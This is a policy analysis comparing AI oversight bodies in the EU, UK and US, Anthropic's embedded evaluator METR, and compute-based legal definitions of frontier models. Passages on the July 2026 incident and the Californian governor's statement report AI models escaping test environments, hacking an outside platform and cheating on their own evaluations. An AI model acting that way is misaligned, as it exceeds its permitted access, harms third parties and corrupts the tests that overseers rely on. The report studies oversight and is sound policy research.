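The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents some of the developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, was "very cooperative" during that year.

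The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, lists the main ones:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and, if necessary, require access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order a company to correct a problem, and it can have a model taken off the market.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines.

The Commission can evaluate a model before release and fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could owe up to €1.2 billion. The rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters.

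The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers arrived, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office has other staff too, but a year earlier the Commission had about 270 people enforcing the Digital Services Act. The office also gets technical assistance from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so the office gets help from people who need a good relationship with the companies it supervises.

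The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, got extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include testing models, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure. Mätzler, a lawyer on the developers' side, writes that the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested, and that the office had "done its homework".

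The office needed only a small staff to start using its disclosure powers, but judging the answers takes more expertise than writing the questions. Information requests are also an early step in enforcement, so they don't show whether the office could defend a finding in court.

It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. These channels let a small unit learn about problems it would not have found by itself.

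An incident in July showed why the office needs its enforcement powers. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, though lawyers could argue about whether this incident qualified. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for failing to report. If the enforcement powers make a difference, the Commission should hear about the next such incident directly from the developer.

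National governments are further behind. They must supervise most of the AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or scores people for loans. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was 2 August 2025.

The EU has since postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The same package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The EU can therefore change its AI law much faster than the United States changed its rules on medical devices or workplace chemicals. The postponement also gives national authorities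 more time to hire, but they can use it only if their governments fund the hiring.

### The UK: expertise without a right of access

Britain's institute grew out of talks with the companies it now tests. In 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government set up the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

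The page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) describes the institute as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It isn't a regulator, and it still depends on agreements with developers to see their models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two years later, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* was still urging the Labour government to keep that promise.

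The institute has been influential anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations, including the institute, access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The institute found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model, according to Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*. Ministers used this finding in a letter to business leaders on 15 April. In the letter, *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously required rare expertise. An agency with the power to issue fines but nobody able to test Mythos could not have given ministers this advice.

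By September the institute's access looked much less secure. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Whatever Anthropic's reason, the institute had no legal power to demand the model. Its staff were no less skilled than in April, so this is a fairly clear example of expertise losing value without that power.

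Companies may speak more openly to researchers who can't fine them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but says it treads a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If the institute became a regulator, companies might send lawyers to its meetings instead of engineers. That would be a real loss, but companies can withdraw voluntary access just when testing matters most.

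The institute is also close to the government. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists both support for home-grown AI companies and protection from threats as aims of the same government package.

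In a letter to the institute's director, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that a meeting requested in July was not confirmed until September. The delay may just reflect the summer break, but an institute without its own statute has fewer formal duties to explain itself.

### The US: a similar start with much less money

The US Department of Commerce created its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every leading developer.

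President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute remained, but the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well.

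The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The Associated Press then reported, citing two former officials, that the government had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

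Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. CAISSI has no power over developers, so its findings matter only if someone with power acts on them. The administration showed that it can act when, according to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

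But the public can't tell whether the White House follows CAISI's advice if nobody publishes it. The dates don't show whether the closer relationship caused the centre to stop publishing. Congress was asking about the halt two months before the reported move, but around April the Commerce Secretary had already invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre.

### Executive Order 14409

CAISI now has a role in a voluntary federal scheme for testing models before release, which Trump established in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. He had rejected an earlier version of the order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the final order as scaled back and calls its voluntary approach "a workable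 starting point".

The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out the scheme:

1. Government agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
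4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as infrastructure companies can improve their defences early.

This part of the order expressly doesn't authorise a licence or permit requirement for new models. The Congressional Research Service points out that the scheme could miss important models if major developers decline to take part, and that the order relies on money Congress has already provided.

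The NSA has its own cyber experts, so the US government knows more about hacking than CAISI's small budget suggests. But it is unclear how much of that expertise applies to other dangers, such as models that evade human control.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, and that no outside expert can catch mistakes. It proposes bringing in government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on AI developers for money. Outsiders also knew little about how the scheme worked. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

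That month the White House also agreed a safety pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with leading companies. The companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but by November the administration had not said how it would check that they did.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in giving private evaluators access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR "employee-like access". The company wants evaluators to have expertise in advanced models, own no shares in it and not depend on it financially or operationally.

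METR's first major report under this arrangement estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week that is about 1,100 hours, close to the average the FDA reported in the 1980s for the full review of one medical device. METR interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, including data on test scores, computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

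METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate draws on an index combining scores from many tests, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called this substantially uncertain.

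Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could support several interpretations. Other experts might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same data, but they can't examine the redacted evidence.

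*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the document published with an earlier Anthropic model put the speed-up at about 1.7, and that adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. The estimate changed only modestly, but the access meant that people outside the company had now examined the evidence behind it.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It accepted in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

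This disagreement weakens the objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published before the assessment, that METR was too close to Anthropic. Gyges cited METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argued that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

The point about authority still holds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't tell its government supervisors to leave. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would use legal power to obtain evidence that METR saw but couldn't publish.

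Private access also varies between companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

Legal powers wouldn't solve every problem that METR faces. Ajeya Cotra, who works there but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing puts "the cart before the horse". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies seldom make safety claims precise enough to verify. A regulator with the power to fine would face the same difficulty. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence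 so that researchers can develop better standards, which would make disclosure useful even before anyone knows how to audit the evidence.

### The same order with different results

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act | Part of a government department | Part of the Commerce Department | Agreement with the company |
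| Powers over developers | Documents, evaluation, restrictions, fines | None | None | None |
| Staff or budget | 36 people in the evaluation unit | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks |
| Access to models | Can require it | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement |
| Publication | Publishes guidance | Publishes research | Has stopped publishing test reports | Published, with redactions |
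| Independence | Inside the Commission, which also promotes AI | Vice-chair advises the government's AI Taskforce | Staff report informally to the White House | Works at the company's discretion |

The British and American institutes started in the same month, both with experts but no powers. Three years later, the British institute had eight times the American one's budget and was still publishing, while the American one had stopped. The order in which they gained powers and expertise was the same, so it can't explain this difference. Political support is a better explanation, which fits the view that order is only a symptom.

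The order in which powers and expertise arrive may still help to explain what the two institutes have in common. Both need developers' permission to test models, and neither has a legal duty to publish that outsiders could enforce in court, the way outsiders can enforce the EPA's deadlines. A new government also seems able to redirect an expert body easily when no statute backs it.

However, these cases mostly show the effect of having or lacking powers, rather than of gaining them in a particular order. To test order, researchers need bodies that end up with both powers and expertise but gain them in different sequences. Britain's institute has not received powers, and the EU's evaluation unit is still small. A comparison would be much more informative if both had 200 engineers and the same legal powers in 2030.

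The EU's powers are only four months old. Ireland's largest data protection cases took two to six years, so it is too early to say how well the AI Office enforces its law.

The politics also differ, because most leading developers are American and the US government can put pressure on them in ways that Brussels and London can't. The release of Mythos and the attack on Hugging Face, which came within a few months, alarmed governments on both sides of the Atlantic. If the AI Office doubles its staff in 2027, politicians may have funded the expansion because of its new powers, or they may have been frightened enough to fund it anyway.

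### What to measure by 2028

Researchers could start collecting comparable records now, while the bodies still differ so much. Five would be especially useful:

- Access: which major models each body tested, for how long, and how many days before release.
- Technical staff: how many people can test a model themselves, what they cost, and how many leave each year.
- Publication: how many completed evaluations each body published, how long it took, and how much of the important evidence it left out.
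- Enforcement: how long companies took to answer requests or correct problems, and whether orders and fines survived in court.
- Independence: how often a finding changed after a company or minister saw it, and why.

Researchers should report access to the most capable models separately, because these models matter most and an overall rate doesn't show whether they were tested. If companies release ten major models in a year and Britain's institute tests eight, its rate is 80% even if the two it missed are the most capable.

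Researchers need a test of skill that doesn't depend on access. An outside team could give the AI Office, the British institute and CAISI the same model with ten hidden flaws. If the AI Office found four in 2027 and eight in 2028, its ability to test models would have improved. To attribute the improvement to its new powers, researchers would also need to compare it with similar Commission units that gained none.

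The best way to see what powers add might be for the AI Office and the British institute to evaluate the same model at the same time. Only the AI Office could demand answers from the company. Researchers could list the facts each body obtained and check which ones the company had refused to give voluntarily. If the British institute learned just as much, voluntary access would look more effective than the events of September suggest. The two bodies would have to work separately until both had finished, so that neither learned from the other.

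A larger test of whether order matters begins inside the EU in December 2027, when most of the high-risk rules take effect. National authorities will then enforce the same law with very different numbers of experts. Researchers could record each authority's technical staff before that date and follow its first year of cases, comparing countries with similar budgets and numbers of AI companies.

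## How early legal definitions of advanced AI have aged

An oversight body can usually act only on models that fall within a legal definition, whatever its staff and powers. The EU and California define the most advanced models partly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Their thresholds are only one to three years old, but developers can already train equally capable models with far fewer operations. Definitions in China, the EU and the United States that don't depend on compute have had different problems.

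### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, before training starts. For a typical language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. An official with no engineering staff can compare that figure with a legal limit, but finding out whether a model can hack a power company takes specialists and usually a finished model.

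SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, requires the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the review must aim for a simple test that lets developers tell early whether a definition applies to them and lets outsiders verify the answer. Supporters quoted in a California Legislature analysis said the law's threshold identifies companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

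### What each law counts

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. The Act's recitals include initial training, fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data in that total. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and can argue that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk.

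California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A company can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages, because the total includes the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model.

The two laws differ more when one company builds on another's model. Suppose one developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second uses another 1.2 × 10²⁵ to improve it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the second company takes on a developer's duties because it used more than a third as much compute as the first. In California, the combined total of 4.2 × 10²⁵ is below the threshold. Even if the first developer had used 2 × 10²⁶, the second would still not be a "frontier developer", because that term covers only those who have used, or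 intend to use, enough compute to cross the threshold themselves.

SB 53's definition also doesn't mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. The small model could have much of the larger one's ability while using little compute of its own. An earlier version of New York's RAISE bill covered models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

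RAISE is now law and applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, the same threshold California uses for "large" developers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that companies must register by 1 January 2027 and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models.

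Congress may override all three. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would freeze state laws on AI development and require audits of four leading developers twice a year. The draft met opposition from House Democrats within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive was still calling for a federal safety law. California's law had been in force since January, and Illinois's was due to start in 2027.

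### How fast a compute threshold ages

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If so, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after t years. The time needed for a tenfold fall is log 10 ÷ log 6, or 1.29 years, which is about 15 months. The result depends on the rate:

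| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 12 months |

At the middle rate, 15 months after a model had just crossed California's threshold, a developer could match it with a model that fell below both California's threshold and the EU's.

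This calculation assumes that efficiency gains apply evenly to training runs of every size, which is doubtful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes training 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times at 10²⁰. A developer reproducing an old ability with less compute would therefore lose part of the gain. If the sixfold improvement shrank to threefold in the second year because the run was smaller, the ability would take 5.6 × 10²⁴ operations after two years, twice the figure in the table.

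The table also describes old abilities becoming cheaper, which neither law mainly addresses. The AI Act defines its category by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's department must keep the definition of "frontier model" current with the frontier. SB 53's drafters included a finding, recorded in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. The gap was deliberate, but a cheap model that can help someone make a weapon remains just as dangerous when better models exist.

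Missing the newest models is a plainer failure, and California's threshold has already missed some. On 4 December, 14 months after SB 53 became law, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's data on its training progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), so California's broad way of counting wouldn't put those models over the threshold.

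Anthropic probably remains covered. Kaplan's statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and any company that has begun training such a model is a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified frontier model, so Anthropic could release a smaller model without one, however capable it was. A rival that reached the same level without ever using 10²⁶ operations would have no obligations under the law. The threshold therefore identifies large companies better than it identifies advanced models, and it may stop doing even that as efficient newcomers catch up.

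Kaplan's disclosure also casts doubt on whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the post by backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic trained one family of Claude models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure, he worked through the implications of a figure four times lower. The first figure is well above California's threshold and the second is below it. An outsider who can't tell which is right can't tell whether the law applies, and has to rely on the developer or on a regulator with the power to demand records.

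### Who can move the threshold

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a single model as having systemic risk even if it is below the 10²⁵ threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers evidence such as test results, model size and the number of users. It can also change the threshold for every model by a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they ask for more time. The Act names improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change.

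Designation is useful when a model is unexpectedly capable, but each designation takes expert work, and the AI Office's evaluation unit is small. Changing the threshold takes fewer decisions, but the Act requires it only "when necessary" and sets no date.

California's technology department must send recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can change the law. The comment period for the department's first report closed on 1 June, six months before Kaplan published the most relevant evidence. The department can still consider his figures, but other developers and academics could not respond to them in the consultation.

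Earlier bills would have given officials more authority. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, began with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million. A new state body would have set the compute figure from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. An early version of SB 53 let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation (California Assembly). Legislators then replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a later California Assembly analysis. The change keeps an important decision with elected politicians but also lets companies fight each revision in the legislature.

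Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes AB 1, a bill introduced on 7 December that would lower the threshold in California's definition to 10²⁵, require evaluators to work inside developers and strengthen enforcement. The Attorney General is a sponsor. If the bill passes, California will have corrected its definition far faster than OSHA corrected its exposure limits.

Cutting the threshold tenfold, to 10²⁵ operations, would make up for only about 15 months of efficiency gains if efficiency improves sixfold a year. An ordinary California bill signed in the autumn of 2027 would take effect in January 2028. By then, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations when SB 53 became law would take about 1.8 × 10²⁴, less than a fifth of the new threshold. The lower threshold would still catch more of the newest models, as long as their developers kept using large amounts of compute.

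Former White House adviser David Sacks opposes a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that it is about 100 times below the compute used for leading models and that compliance costs would favor rich laboratories over smaller ones. Kaplan's figures weaken the first point, since some leading models used less than a tenth of the 10²⁷ operations Sacks had in mind. The second point depends on which duties the threshold triggers. SB 53 requires only large developers, as measured by revenue, to publish full safety frameworks, so a lower compute threshold needn't put that burden on a company with little revenue. But a revenue test could miss a well-funded start-up that trains a very capable model before it sells anything.

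California's definition could also become harder to change as other governments adopt related ones. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) notes that SB 53 has already inspired laws in New York and Illinois, and expects that early choices about which companies to cover will shape California's approach for years. California's Department of Technology must also align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted 10²⁶ operations as the national threshold, the department would have a legal reason to keep it.

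### China's early definition

China added to its early legal definition within a year. On 25 November 2022 it issued rules on "deep synthesis", its term for technology that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. The rules required providers to label artificial content. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. Neuillé (2025) argues in *“The Chicken Or The Egg” Of AI Regulation* that the chatbot's popularity made the rules inadequate and even their terminology obsolete. In August 2023 China brought in further measures that used the more familiar term "generative AI".

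The case is weaker evidence of a bad definition than Neuillé suggests. The deep synthesis rules already listed software that writes text and answers questions, so they would have covered a Chinese version of ChatGPT. The officials had not anticipated how many people would use such software or what new duties its developers should have. The 2023 measures added those duties and left the earlier rules in force, which Mahoney and Thelen call layering.

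The second set of rules took effect less than nine months after the government issued the first. The Cyberspace Administration of China led both efforts and didn't have to wait for a legislature. That speed helps when the technology changes suddenly, but an agency that can tighten rules this easily can also use them for other purposes, such as censorship, with little resistance from courts or opposition parties.

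### When the danger comes before release

Some definitions fail because they start to apply too late. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market. This approach comes from product safety law, where it makes sense because a faulty product can't harm customers while it is still in the laboratory.

The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test. If a model is not yet on the market, its developer could argue that such an incident falls within the Act's testing exemption. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an accidental escape. A better reply to the developer is that Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks from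 "development" as well as from sale and use. The exemption and Article 55 are hard to reconcile, and a court may have to decide which prevails.

Changing the compute threshold wouldn't settle this, because a model far above 10²⁵ operations could still be exempt while its developer tests it. The problem is also larger than one incident. The California governor's statement *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and it recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. California already collects summaries of developers' catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, but only for models above its compute threshold.

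### A threshold the public can't see

The American scheme under Executive Order 14409 avoids both problems because its classified threshold is based directly on hacking ability and the assessment takes place before release. A model that reaches the threshold with a tenth of the usual compute is still covered. The director of the National Security Agency can presumably raise or lower the threshold without waiting for Congress, and keeping it secret makes it harder for developers to train a model just to pass the test.

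The drawbacks are that the definition covers only one kind of danger, developers take part voluntarily, and outsiders can't check it. Because the NSA director both sets and applies the threshold, the public would have no way to know if it were out of date or if the agency changed it to favour a particular company. Developers also can't calculate in advance whether a model will qualify, which they can do when the threshold is based on compute.

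Some outside checking is possible without publishing the tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in government-funded research centres while leaving the final decision to federal agencies. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models, because nobody can currently tell why one company qualifies and another doesn't.

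| Definition | What it measures | Who can change it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU systemic risk | Compute above 10²⁵, or designation | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | The threshold, but rarely a model's exact compute |
| California frontier model | Compute above 10²⁶ | State legislature | The threshold, but rarely a model's exact compute |
| China's generative AI measures | Type of service | Government agencies | The text of the rules |
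| US covered frontier model | Hacking ability | NSA director | Neither the threshold nor the results |

The EU has the best balance in principle. The Commission can act within months, and its threshold is public, so critics can tell when it is out of date. The American threshold measures danger more directly, but only people with access to secret material can tell whether it works. Outside checks matter less for a voluntary scheme than for one with fines, but they would matter a great deal if Congress later made the American scheme compulsory.

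### Lock-in or delay

None of these definitions is final. California's threshold is barely a year old, the legislature is considering a correction, and researchers haven't agreed on a better measure than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Using pretraining loss would account for better algorithms, but Kaplan points out that it isn't affected by reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as coding. A limit based on pretraining loss alone could therefore miss dangerous abilities that developers add afterwards.

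In California, the evidence for lock-in would be a series of department reports recommending the same workable change while the legislature repeatedly failed to adopt it. There would also have to be evidence of what was blocking the change, such as opposition from companies whose models fall just below the threshold, or states each refusing to act before the others. If AB 1 took two years to pass, that would be a delay rather than lock-in. Nor would it be lock-in if legislators rejected the bill because they thought the cost to small developers outweighed the benefit, since that would be a policy choice unrelated to the threshold having come first.

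In the EU, a growing number of designations below 10²⁵ with no change to the threshold would be a sign that the Commission was working around a rule it knew to be wrong, as FDA reviewers did with their "de novo" submissions. A delegated act takes time to draft and allows at least three months for objections, so a year's wait after the AI Office publicly recommended a new figure might still be ordinary delay. Ordinary delay would be a much weaker explanation if the wait lasted several years and companies defended the old figure because they had built their compliance systems around it.

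## Rules for the order in which to build an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator is a public or private body that tests AI models or audits the companies that develop them. A legislature can give a new evaluator a few powers before it has enough experts to use every power, pay for the staff to use those few, and add stricter powers as the staff show that they can judge the technology. Some early definitions will be wrong, so the law needs a way to correct them.

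### Planned adaptation

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) studied regulators that correct their own rules by design. They counted a programme only if somebody had committed in advance to re-examine the rule and was gathering new evidence for that purpose. Of 32 US federal initiatives to revise old rules, only five qualified.

More than half failed because the agency didn't seem to have carried them out or because they changed only minor requirements. Others produced evidence but no changes. The highway safety agency, for example, published studies of how well its old rules had worked, but the staff McCray and colleagues interviewed knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

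The five schemes that qualified covered air pollution, aviation safety, drugs already on the market, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Pressure for them generally came from outside the agencies. McCray and colleagues think agencies resist such schemes because reopening a rule takes money from new work and can look like weakness. But they see an important benefit in giving researchers a reason to study questions that regulators would otherwise have closed for good. Congress paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles partly because the EPA was due to review its limits.

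For *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation*, Bennear and Wiener (2021) interviewed staff at several American agencies and found that agencies reviewed rules more regularly when a statute set the interval than when it only required review "periodically". But a set interval doesn't guarantee a review. OSHA must review some of its rules every ten years, but its staff said they were still working through the first round. Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent where technology changes quickly and less frequent where reviews are expensive, although most laws don't explain the interval they set.

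This research shows that planned adaptation is possible but rare. It doesn't show that planning caused the good results, because air pollution and aviation safety also attract unusual amounts of money and public attention.

### Britain's embryo research authority

Britain regulated embryo research in stages. In 1984, six years after the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority with legal powers. Parliament took another six years to legislate. In the meantime, in March 1985, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority (AIM25, *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*). Clinics and researchers applied for licences, and the authority's members normally visited them before deciding. The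 Medical Research Council funded the authority from its existing grant, and the government expected the cost to be "modest" (Hansard (1985)).

The authority had no legal power over anyone who ignored it, but the threat of a ban on embryo research gave scientists a strong reason to cooperate. In February 1985, MPs had voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have imposed one. Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?* recounts how the bill's opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time. AI companies face no comparable threat, so they may be less willing to cooperate with a voluntary body.

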